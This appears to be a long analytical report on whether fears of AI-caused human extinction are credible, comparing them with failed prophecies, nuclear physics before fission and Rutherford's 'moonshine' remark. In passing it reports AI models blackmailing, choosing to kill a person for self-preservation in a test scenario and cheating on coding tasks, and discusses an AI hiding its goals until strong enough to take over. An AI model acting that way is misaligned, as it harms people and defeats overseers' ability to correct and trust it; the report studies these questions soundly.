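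Selection effects can also weaken the sceptic's argument. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that replies to the charge that worried researchers are just "doomsday prophets", points out that a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and nobody would be left to record it. People alive in any century will find that every past prediction of extinction failed, even if the danger was considerable.

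That weakens the sceptic's record but doesn't make it worthless. People would have survived a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so if the prophets had often been nearly right, history would contain many correct predictions of disasters on that scale. A long run of failures is also limited evidence. Under Laplace's rule, which follows from Bayes's assumptions, if something has failed to happen on n occasions, the chance that it happens on the next is 1/(n + 2). It would take 998 failed predictions, all comparable to the new one, to bring the chance down to one in 1,000.

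### The record of failed predictions

Most of the known failed predictions of catastrophe were religious prophecies. Many thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return in October 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping predicted that Judgement Day would come on 21 May 2011. Scientists have also made failed predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, but famine killed far fewer.

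The best-known attempts to score forecasters deal with technology in general. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and thought their record was fine. That year the programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found most of their predictions wrong. The two reviews differed in whom they included and how generously they graded. Most of the predictions were about what people would invent and when, so their accuracy is some evidence about the first step of the usual argument for AI extinction risk, that developers will build highly capable AI, but very little about the last, that everyone then dies.

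There is less evidence about fears of catastrophe. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay whose writer admits a natural impulse to find such fears unrealistic, reviews the best-known scientific examples and concludes that there have been few serious fears of extinction. The details of the false alarms are informative because the alarms were wrong for different reasons.

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape the laboratory and give people cancer. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment rules for riskier experiments. The feared epidemic has not come in the half century since. Sceptics can count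 this as a false alarm, but the biologists never claimed that the danger was real. They asked for time to find out whether it was, and they could test it by experiment. *On AI Doom* also observes that they did not really fear extinction.

"Grey goo" is one of the sceptic's examples of an implausible catastrophe that never happened. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that tiny self-copying machines could escape and consume everything alive. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing at that scale would not need machines able to copy themselves in the wild, and nobody has built any. Grey goo is therefore an odd example for the sceptic, because the prediction was never tested. AI developers, by contrast, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to build their technology.

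The collider fears came closest to a straightforward refutation. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, and an American machine before it, some people believed that the collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Members of the public telephoned CERN in tears, according to *On AI Doom*, and physicists received death threats. The physicists had a good answer. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon with more energy than the new machine could produce for billions of years, and both were still there. The specialists had never been seriously worried. (The Manhattan Project's fear of igniting the atmosphere, which specialists did have, also ended in a calculation.)

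Other warnings are hard to judge right or wrong because people acted on them. After 1 January 2000, many people decided that the millennium bug, a fault in how older programs stored dates, had been a hoax. *On AI Doom* puts the cost of the repairs at $300–600 billion and says that many systems would have failed without them, though it also calls the risks overblown. Warnings about the hole in the ozone layer are also hard to judge, because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

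*Memetic Judo #1* includes Will Petillo's tally of four doomsday claims that many relevant experts supported. He marks the Malthusian crisis, in which population outruns food, as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as true or probably true but averted through human effort. Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that the marking is subjective. It is also generous, because none of the four clearly threatened every human being, and a determined advocate could call nearly any failed prediction "true but averted". But a sceptic who marks all four as simple failures is too harsh. Four cases, three of them disputed, are too few to give a base rate for such predictions.

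### Which claims to compare it with

The sceptic and the defender could agree about every case above and still reach different base rates, because they would count different cases as comparable to AI. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, regards AI as "roughly a normal science like physics or biology", dangerous in the way those are and perhaps more so. No science has killed everyone, so this comparison gives a low base rate for extinction, but it is less reassuring than it seems because physics produced the hydrogen bomb. One commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* compares a rogue superintelligence with new machines, which nearly always break down early in testing, and doubts that it would run without a fault until it had defeated everyone.

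Others compare the claim with prophecies. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables, and for not setting out its premises cleanly. If that is right, the book resembles Miller's sermons in this respect. But Miller named a date, and in October 1844 people could see that he was wrong. The AI extinction claim has no date, so it is harder to refute than his prophecy, but it also can't be counted as a failed one.

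Defenders of the fear of AI extinction prefer to compare it with the fear of nuclear weapons. *On AI Doom* concludes that this is the best comparison because only the fear of nuclear weapons has lasted so long and had so many experts behind it. But one case is too few to give a base rate, and nuclear weapons have not caused extinction in eight decades. *On AI Doom* gives much of the credit for that to the diplomats who worked against the spread of the weapons, though it is hard to say how much they deserve.

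*Memetic Judo #1* offers a further reason to distrust the older cases, taken from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. A sword can do more harm than a club, an explosives factory can flatten a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If the largest possible accident keeps growing, it will one day be large enough to kill everyone, and a record compiled in the age of swords will be no guide to that risk. Like the sceptic, Leahy extrapolates from past experience, but he uses the size of explosions rather than the number of failed prophecies. His trend doesn't show that AI will be the technology that makes such an accident possible, or when that will happen, and it leaves out the growth in people's ability to protect themselves.

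Price and Hume had already run into this difficulty. The king of Siam took his evidence to be about water, and Price replied that it was about water in hot countries. But the king could not have known that temperature mattered without knowing something about freezing. People likewise choose a class for AI extinction by the feature they think important, and that depends partly on what they make of the argument. Those who find the argument convincing group it with claims that experts believe, while those who don't group it with predictions of the end of the world. The base rate therefore cannot settle the dispute, because each side's choice of cases already reflects some of its conclusion.

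Someone unsure which reference class fits AI extinction can average the estimates from each, weighted by how apt she thinks each class is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the class of doomsday prophecies implies a 0.1% chance of extinction and the class of dangers that worried many experts implies 10%. If she thinks the two equally apt, her estimate should be about 5%. For it to be below 1%, she has to be at least 91% sure that the prophecies are the right comparison. Doubt about the class therefore weakens the sceptic's case more than the defender's, although a sceptic may answer that 10% is much too high.

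Looking at how expert opinion changed as people studied the danger may be a better way to choose than resemblance. The biologists relaxed within a few years of Asilomar, and Drexler himself came to think that grey goo was avoidable. Opinion on AI seems to be moving in the other direction. *On AI Doom* says that the median AI researcher now puts the chance of extinction above 10% and that the figure is rising. This is only weak evidence against grouping AI with the false alarms, because survey answers depend on how the question is worded and worry can spread among colleagues without new evidence.

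We can also ask what evidence specialists had when they called a fear groundless. The collider physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had already caused similar collisions many times without disaster. A sceptic who thinks that AI extinction belongs with the collider fears needs comparable evidence and cannot rely on the strangeness of the idea.

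## The objection that atomic physics had a demonstrated mechanism

Critics of the parity reply ask for evidence too, and many of them think the comparison with the atomic bomb fails on this point. By the time any government paid for a bomb, physicists had a demonstrated mechanism, meaning a process that leads to the harm and has parts people had observed and could measure. They knew that a uranium nucleus split by a neutron releases about 200 million electronvolts, some 50 million times the energy from burning one atom of carbon. They also knew that it releases two or three neutrons on average, each of which might split another nucleus.

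The rest is mostly arithmetic. Let k be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. Starting from a single fission, generation n contains kⁿ fissions. If k is less than 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the 80th generation contains about 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions, which use up roughly half a kilogram of uranium and release as much energy as 9,000 tons of TNT. Each generation takes about ten billionths of a second, so 80 generations take less than a millionth of a second. Anyone who doubted the bomb had to dispute a number in this calculation, although engineers still had to find enough uranium of the right kind and hold it together for that long.

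Nobody can do a calculation like this for AI extinction, because the usual argument has four steps and the probability of each is unmeasured for a system more capable than people.

### What the critics say is missing

The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in a Financial Times column in April 2024 that "we had a theory of fission, and we have no such theory of AGI". He prefers to compare AI with the Apollo programme. In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), a longer version of the column, he points out that engineers knew the rocket's weight, thrust and fuel and the distance to the Moon, so Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out whether it would arrive. AI developers keep making language models bigger and the models keep improving, but nobody knows why they work so well or how far they have to go.

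This is a better reason for uncertainty than for dismissal. Someone who doesn't know how far away the Moon is can't say that the rocket will fall short. Evans accepts this. He knows of no physical law that rules out AGI, and when he asks whether the models will get there, he answers "Maybe!" He expects AI to end up as just more software, but calls this "the answer I prefer".

If he is right that nobody has a theory of why language models work, then developers built them without one, and a critic who had demanded a theory first would have wrongly predicted that they would fail.

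The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words. Boing Boing retold it approvingly in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026). Cegłowski begins with the physicists at Los Alamos who asked whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts, and the physicists had to work out whether the reaction would keep itself going. Cegłowski says they could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were "fairly well understood". He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He also argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether it is a quantity that can keep increasing.

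Cegłowski thinks the study of the mind is roughly where alchemy was in the seventeenth century, when careful experimenters lacked instruments precise enough to show that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients. This comparison supports his opponents more than him because, as he says himself, people did eventually turn one metal into another, and also made a new metal, two handfuls of which can destroy a city. A sceptic in 1650 could have said correctly that the alchemists had no theory, but he could not have inferred from this how dangerous their subject would become.

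The most exacting version of the objection comes from Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that is supported by evidence and makes predictions about today's systems. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case as evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that, in an invented scenario, chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, and a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. They attribute these to "alien drives". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are familiar human behaviour, so the list fits a theory of human drives better.

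One reader of the essay replied that drives don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster. That is a fair point about the danger, but the list still isn't evidence for the book's theory, because a theory supported by both strange and ordinary misbehaviour isn't tested by either.

The essay's other argument is about hidden motives. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The plot is logically possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. The comparison is a good reply to the idea that present chatbots are secretly plotting. It is weaker for systems more capable than people, because we trust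 colleagues from long experience of colleagues, which we lack with such systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that the missing mechanism makes estimates of AI extinction risk unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from the record of similar events, a trusted model of how the event would come about, or personal judgement. AI extinction has no such record or model, which leaves judgement. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

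A good record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling from their scores which is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of every remote danger by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent score.

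Narayanan and Kapoor argue against governments restricting AI because of such a number. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. It also counts against Huang's 0%, though a forecast for a date as near as 2030 needs less support.

### Five levels of demonstration

People on both sides say that a danger has or hasn't been "demonstrated" as if this were a yes-or-no matter. It is easier to see where they disagree on a scale of five levels, which is this report's own:

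1. People know of a source of power.
2. Someone has described a process that would release it.
3. Researchers have observed the parts of the process.
4. Measurements show whether the whole process would run.
5. It has happened.

A novelist can reach level 2, as Kurt Vonnegut did in *Cat's Cradle* with Ice-9, a form of water that stays solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9, so that one crystal could freeze the oceans. Nobody has observed any part of this mechanism. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the objection that if Ice-9 were possible, the jostling molecules in the sea would have made some by now. He thinks this shows that Ice-9 won't appear by chance any time soon, but is little evidence of whether someone could design it. He also says that a compelling story alone means little.

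The fear of igniting the atmosphere reached level 4, and the calculation showed that the atmosphere would not ignite. When Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote it up in 1946, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at the temperatures involved. They assumed reaction rates they considered extravagantly high and found that the burning air would still lose energy faster than it gained it. Reaching level 4 can therefore rule out a danger as well as confirm one, and it doesn't always require an exact value for every quantity.

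The objection is that the bomb had reached level 4 before anyone built it and that AI extinction has not. This is true of the bomb in 1945, but atomic energy was nowhere near level 4 in September 1933, the date the parity reply usually cites. A critic who relies on measured fission therefore has to explain what people should have believed before fission was measured. The levels also describe what people know, and a process can happen before anyone has measured it, just as people burned down forests for thousands of years before anyone understood combustion.

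### Catastrophes that nobody can test or publish

Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so critics can't sensibly wait for level 5, and the more careful critics don't. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

Critics of the claim that AI could kill everyone also complain that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad", as Nielsen heard one AI investor put it. Nielsen sympathised, but he thinks the vagueness is something "to celebrate and preserve". The most convincing argument that a technology could end humanity would be a set of working instructions for doing it. Someone who published cheap, verifiable directions for an antimatter bomb would win the argument but might also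 end the world. Even supplying one or two of the missing steps would make the catastrophe slightly easier to cause.

He faced this choice himself when he published his January 2026 talk as *Which Future?* (2026). The talk included a section on specific viruses that might cause pandemics, which he cut from the published text though all of it was already public. He remarks there that critics can call such a discussion too vague if it omits the details and irresponsible if it includes them.

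Nielsen sees two further obstacles. First, a strong enough argument for a catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it, so the best arguments would tend to be about disasters that never happened. Second, a route to extinction that a person can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence. If a defender lays out a plan, critics will say that people could already carry it out or that it has a flaw, and if the defender says only that a superintelligence would find something better, they will call that magic.

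All this explains why a defender might say little, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A crank with no argument at all could plead the same need for secrecy. Nielsen says so fairly plainly: the obstacles exist "regardless of whether concerns about ASI xrisk are well-founded or total baloney". (By "xrisk" he means existential risk.)

The need for secrecy also applies to only part of the argument. It is strongest for the last step, where everyone dies, and for plans that people could carry out, such as making a virus. Researchers could publish any evidence that training often gives AI systems goals their makers didn't intend, or that systems resist being switched off, without giving anyone a weapon. Even for the last step, a defender could show the details to a few trusted specialists, who could then report whether they were convinced. A critic can reasonably excuse the defender from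 publishing those details and still expect public evidence for the earlier steps.

### Castle Bravo

Defenders can also question how much protection a calculation gives. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT) and got 15. Nielsen puts the excess alone at about 600 times the Hiroshima blast. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

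The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons would turn the lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and believed that the lithium-7 would do nothing. But it also produced tritium, and much faster than they expected. The designers were among the world's best nuclear physicists, and nine years after the first atomic bombs they had missed an important reaction in an ingredient they had chosen themselves. Cegłowski's remark that the laws were fairly well understood also applied to them.

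Nielsen compares this mistake with the 1946 calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and writes that he is glad the physicists got the lithium wrong and the nitrogen right. Castle Bravo's yield was about two and a half times the prediction, which was a disaster for the people downwind. An error that size in the atmospheric calculation would have killed everyone unless the margin of safety was larger.

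The implications for AI are less clear. Castle Bravo shows that level 4 is fallible, so a critic can't assume that surprises stop there. But although the designers misjudged the size of the explosion, they were right that there would be one. If experts with a measured mechanism can be wrong by a factor of two and a half, experts without one could be wrong by far more, in either direction.

### Whether anyone could calculate what an agent will do

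The critics can grant all of this and still ask for level 4. Asteroids show that the request isn't absurd. Nobody has seen an asteroid kill off a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often one large enough to do so will arrive. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe, astronomers use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, extend that trend to larger impacts nobody has seen, and separately estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, whereas the future of AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

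A defender could try the same method with AI, by recording many small incidents in which systems act against their makers' wishes and extrapolating to large ones. This is safe with asteroids because a big rock obeys the same laws as a small one. But an AI system that can plan might behave differently once people can no longer switch it off. A capable agent may also be able to tell a test from the real thing, whereas a uranium nucleus behaves the same in both. Yudkowsky and Soares build their case on this difference, which they call "the gap between before and after". They argue that developers can test their methods only before the gap, but need them to work on the first attempt after it.

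Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu think there is no such gap. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but nowhere near powerful enough to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground. They expect developers to find and fix problems there, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when repeated release and repair made its models far more controllable. If they are right, each generation of systems is evidence about the next, and something close to level 4 could build up gradually. But Microsoft is a comforting example partly because it consists of people, who can resign, leak documents or go to prison. An AI system in the middle ground that wanted something its makers didn't would have reason to hide that goal until it was stronger, so a long run of good behaviour would be weaker evidence than it looks. How much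 weaker depends on how quickly capability rises and how well developers can detect concealment, and researchers can at least study both.

Some calculations about agents are already possible. Chess players have numerical ratings, and if one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula predicts who will win without predicting the moves. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because someone can be sure of losing to a much better player without knowing how. But the ratings come from large numbers of recorded games under fixed rules. There is no such record for humanity against a more capable opponent, and the real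 contest would have no fixed rules and might not be a contest at all. Cegłowski argues that greater intelligence doesn't always prevail, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier. Greater intelligence wins easily in some contests and hardly matters in others, and nobody has measured which kind a conflict with a superintelligence would be.

Another approach is to look for a limit instead of a prediction, as the 1946 calculation did. Nielsen lists some limits on any superintelligence, such as being unable to violate the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5. These limits are real but much too loose to protect anyone. Tighter limits can be found for a particular system. If a model fails at the tasks that a takeover would require, its developers have good grounds for saying that it can't take over, whatever its goals. That is a respectable level 4 argument for safety,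 but it no longer holds once the next model passes the tests.

In a 2025 talk, Nielsen compares the argument about AI risk with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about global warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and measurement and better models did not produce a consensus until the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen thinks AI risk is still at the stage of simple models. He doubts that it will follow the same path because a superintelligence, unlike carbon dioxide, might do something decisive that nobody less intelligent could have foreseen.

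If Nielsen is right, nobody will ever calculate AI extinction as physicists calculated the bomb, at least not from theory alone. A trained system's goals depend on the details of its training, much as the human body depends on the accidents of evolution, and Nielsen argues that a doctor could not work out how the body functions even from a perfect theory of physics. Researchers therefore have to observe the systems themselves. They can train AI systems repeatedly, vary the conditions and count how often unintended goals appear, which nobody can do with evolution. Because the middle steps of the argument can be measured in this way, critics are entitled to ask for the results.

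Researchers may never be able to measure the last step, the conflict between AI and people, in time. A critic who rejects the AI extinction claim because nobody has calculated that step has no calculation showing that people would win, either.

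## What physicists knew and doubted before fission, 1903 to 1938

In September 1933 nobody could have calculated what an atomic bomb would do, because nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split. Physicists did know that atoms held far more energy than any explosive, and they had argued for thirty years about whether people would ever release it. Many gave their reasons in lectures, letters and newspapers, and some reasons were much better than others.

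### Nuclei, neutrons and chain reactions

Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, a cluster of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element: lithium has three and uranium has 92. Burning a fuel only rearranges the electrons around the nuclei and releases a few electronvolts per atom. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when one volt accelerates it.) A radioactive nucleus releases several million electronvolts (MeV) when it breaks down.

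To change a nucleus, an experimenter has to get something into it. The nucleus is positively charged, so it repels protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei, made of two protons and two neutrons), which must move very fast to get in. A neutron has no charge, so it can get in even when it is moving slowly. James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932 at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, and his discovery made a nuclear chain reaction easier to imagine. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and gave off two, then k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction sets off, could be greater than 1.

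### Thirty years of promises

In 1902 Rutherford and Soddy explained radioactivity as the spontaneous breakdown of atoms. *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (Kragh, 2012) counts this theory among Rutherford's most important work. The next year Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings with no outside source of heat. That put atomic energy at level 1, a known source of power. In a 1904 textbook Rutherford argued that ordinary elements probably held as much energy as radium, because the radioactive elements were heavy but otherwise chemically ordinary. He was partly wrong, because iron and the elements near it have no nuclear energy to release, but later physicists took the general idea seriously.

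Some scientists saw early that atomic energy could be dangerous. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens trace four decades of opinion about it in *Nuclear Fission* (1986). They quote Soddy, who in 1903 called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". He told the Royal Engineers that whoever learned to release this energy would have "a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". Rutherford suggested playfully to a colleague that the right detonator might start a wave of disintegration and turn the whole globe into helium.

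Dynamite explodes because each part of it sets off the next, but Soddy also saw that the break-up of one radioactive atom did not cause another to break up. No one could make radium decay faster, either. In April 1914 Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that every attempt to change the rate had failed.

H. G. Wells avoided this problem in *The World Set Free*, published that year, by imagining scientists who had learned to control the rate and built "atomic bombs". Rutherford said in the same lecture that controlling the rate did not seem "at all promising" at the time. According to *Radio Activity*, a New Zealand Herald reporter asked him about Wells's bombs again that August, when the First World War was a few weeks old. So the idea of an atomic bomb was in print, under that name, three decades before Hiroshima, and the leading expert had been asked about it. Wells had reached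 level 2 on the five-level scale, because he described a process that would release the energy but that nobody knew how to begin.

After the First World War, several scientists were confident that people would learn to control atomic energy. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that this was inevitable, though it might happen soon or take a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it too, but only after travel to the Moon. Francis Aston, a Cambridge physicist who measured the masses of atoms, had better grounds for his confidence. Four hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.8% more than the helium atom they could form, and by Einstein's equation E = mc² the missing mass must be released as energy. Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

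Aston also mentioned the possibility that such a reaction might get out of control and detonate all the water on Earth. He called the chance "too remote to be considered seriously" but gave no calculation. He told people who wanted such research suppressed that our more apelike ancestors had no doubt grumbled about cooked food and the dangers of fire. His argument reverses the parity reply, because it uses past fears that proved groundless to dismiss a new one.

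By 1933 people had reason to be tired of optimistic predictions about atomic energy. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton had wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Newspapers had claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car round the world. When John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a machine at Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, the press promised an end to "irksome manual labour". None of this had happened, and the physicists most able to make it happen were trying to understand the nucleus rather than build engines.

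### What Rutherford said at Leicester

Rutherford answered the newspapers on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Several versions of his remark survive, and they differ on how much he ruled out.

The next day's *Times* carried one of the fuller reports of Rutherford's remarks, which *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints. Rutherford granted that a proton could release "very much more energy than the proton supplied", but said that on average nobody could expect to gain energy "in this way". He called the method very inefficient and said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), which *Nature* printed four days later, signed A. F., gives only his conclusion. It warns people who look for power in atomic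 transmutations that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

Badash and colleagues quote another wording, in which Rutherford says that anyone who claims we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine. In New Zealand, where Rutherford was born, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported under the heading "A theory exploded" that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine. The quotation had changed within two days. His biographer John Campbell warns in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that quotations from him "alter with time and country".

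The version limited to present knowledge was true. Nobody in 1933 had the means to get useful energy from the nucleus, and nobody had the knowledge until December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium had split. The Times version is also true if "in this way" covers the whole passage, because no power station has ever run on protons fired at lithium. *Nature*'s summary is false on its own, since every nuclear power station gets its energy by transforming atoms.

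I think the limited versions are closer to what Rutherford meant. The reasons he gave, as reported in the Times, concern protons, and a few lines before the moonshine sentence, *Nature* calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". But the limited version is rather trivially true, since hardly anyone claimed to have a working atomic engine in 1933, and people who quote the remark want to know what he expected of the future. According to Badash and colleagues, he believed that the nucleus would continue to absorb more energy than it released, which was wrong even if the remark itself was true.

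### The arithmetic behind the remark

Rutherford gave figures in a lecture in January 1936 for the bicentenary of James Watt, who had improved the steam engine. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, the reaction releases about 17 MeV. Only about one proton in 100 million succeeds. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the experimenter supplies 100 million MeV for every 17 MeV that the reactions release:

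100,000,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 5,900,000

So about six million times more energy goes in than comes out. To break even, one proton in 17 would have to succeed.

Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, a rival particle accelerator, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". He and his colleagues in California would keep trying to hit more often. Faster protons do succeed more often, as Rutherford acknowledged, but they also take more energy to accelerate. And nobody can aim at a single nucleus. A proton entering a piece of lithium passes enormous numbers of electrons, loses a little energy to each, and usually slows down before it hits a nucleus, so practice would not bring a six-million-fold improvement.

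On the same figures, if an engineer could use all 17 MeV from one success to accelerate new protons without loss, the energy would be enough for 17 protons. Together they would produce an average of 0.00000017 further successes, which is the value of k. Rutherford's case against protons was therefore about as strong as a case in physics gets. He had reached level 4 for this process, and the measurements showed that it would not sustain itself.

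This arithmetic does not apply to a reaction that is started by neutrons and also releases them. Nobody has to accelerate those neutrons, so k depends on how many are released and how many are lost. Europhysics News (2011) likewise notes that the moonshine remark holds for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction. Rutherford had come quite close to seeing this by 1936. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had found that slow neutrons transform nuclei better than fast ones, and Rutherford told his audience that this opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity "with little expenditure of energy". A chain reaction would do that, but he did not mention one.

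### Whether he was hiding a fear

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford did not believe his own denials. In a 2011 paper on the moonshine remark, which *Advent calendar #23* quotes, Jenkin suggests that Rutherford knew there might be ways to release nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and that his later negative statements followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon in a terrible new war.

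In a public talk in February 1916, Rutherford said he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that the energy would be released too soon. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might someday matter for the country's defence. Hankey thought Rutherford had an intuition about this, but Badash and colleagues can't decide whether it was an intuition or idle talk.

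I am not persuaded that Rutherford was hiding his real view to postpone the bomb. He also told his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to worry about atomic disintegration, adding "I sleep quite soundly at nights". He might have lied to a friend to keep up the concealment, but the letter is at least as easy to explain if he meant it. The Watt lecture is harder to reconcile with concealment, because if he had wanted to postpone the bomb, he would hardly have told a public audience that experimenters lacked only a way to produce slow neutrons with little energy. His private remark to Hankey suggests only that he was less certain than he sounded.

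If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark doesn't help either side of the argument about AI, because Rutherford took the danger seriously and misled the public about it, rather than failing to see it.

### The other doubters and their reasons

The New York Herald Tribune ran an Associated Press story about the Leicester speech under the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". The word "absurd" seems to have come from the headline writer. The American scientists the story quoted in support of Rutherford agreed with him about the technical limits. One of them, Isidor Rabi, argued the other side with Fermi six years later. He was probably right both times, since physicists had learned about fission in between. H. H. Sheldon of New York University disagreed with Rutherford because he was unwilling to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended.

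Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech and a Nobel laureate in physics, was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that people were powerless to do any "titanic physical damage". In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, not very seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years so that human relations could catch up. Millikan was furious with him and with Soddy, whom he accused of raising the "hobgoblin" of atomic energy.

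Millikan's dismissal is one of the clearest cases of incredulity in the record, but he also thought he had data. Aston's measurements showed that only the heaviest elements, which make up less than 1% of matter, would release energy by breaking up. This was good evidence that nobody could set off the whole planet by splitting its atoms. Millikan also used it to dismiss every smaller catastrophe, although it did not rule out titanic damage. Badash and colleagues point out that even 1% of the crust within reach of miners is a great deal of material. They add that Millikan ignored fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which Aston and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had already discussed in public.

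In his letter to Smithells, Rutherford wrote that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The physicists at CERN reasoned in much the same way about their collider, and their argument was good because cosmic rays had already been doing what the collider would do. Rutherford's argument is a fair reason to think that no accident with ordinary rock will blow up the world. But nature does not refine metals and assemble them into bombs, so his argument is a poor reason to think that engineers can't build something that explodes.

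His premise also turned out to be false, because atoms had already disintegrated on a large scale on Earth. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium ore at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago. The reaction ran on and off for a very long time without exploding.

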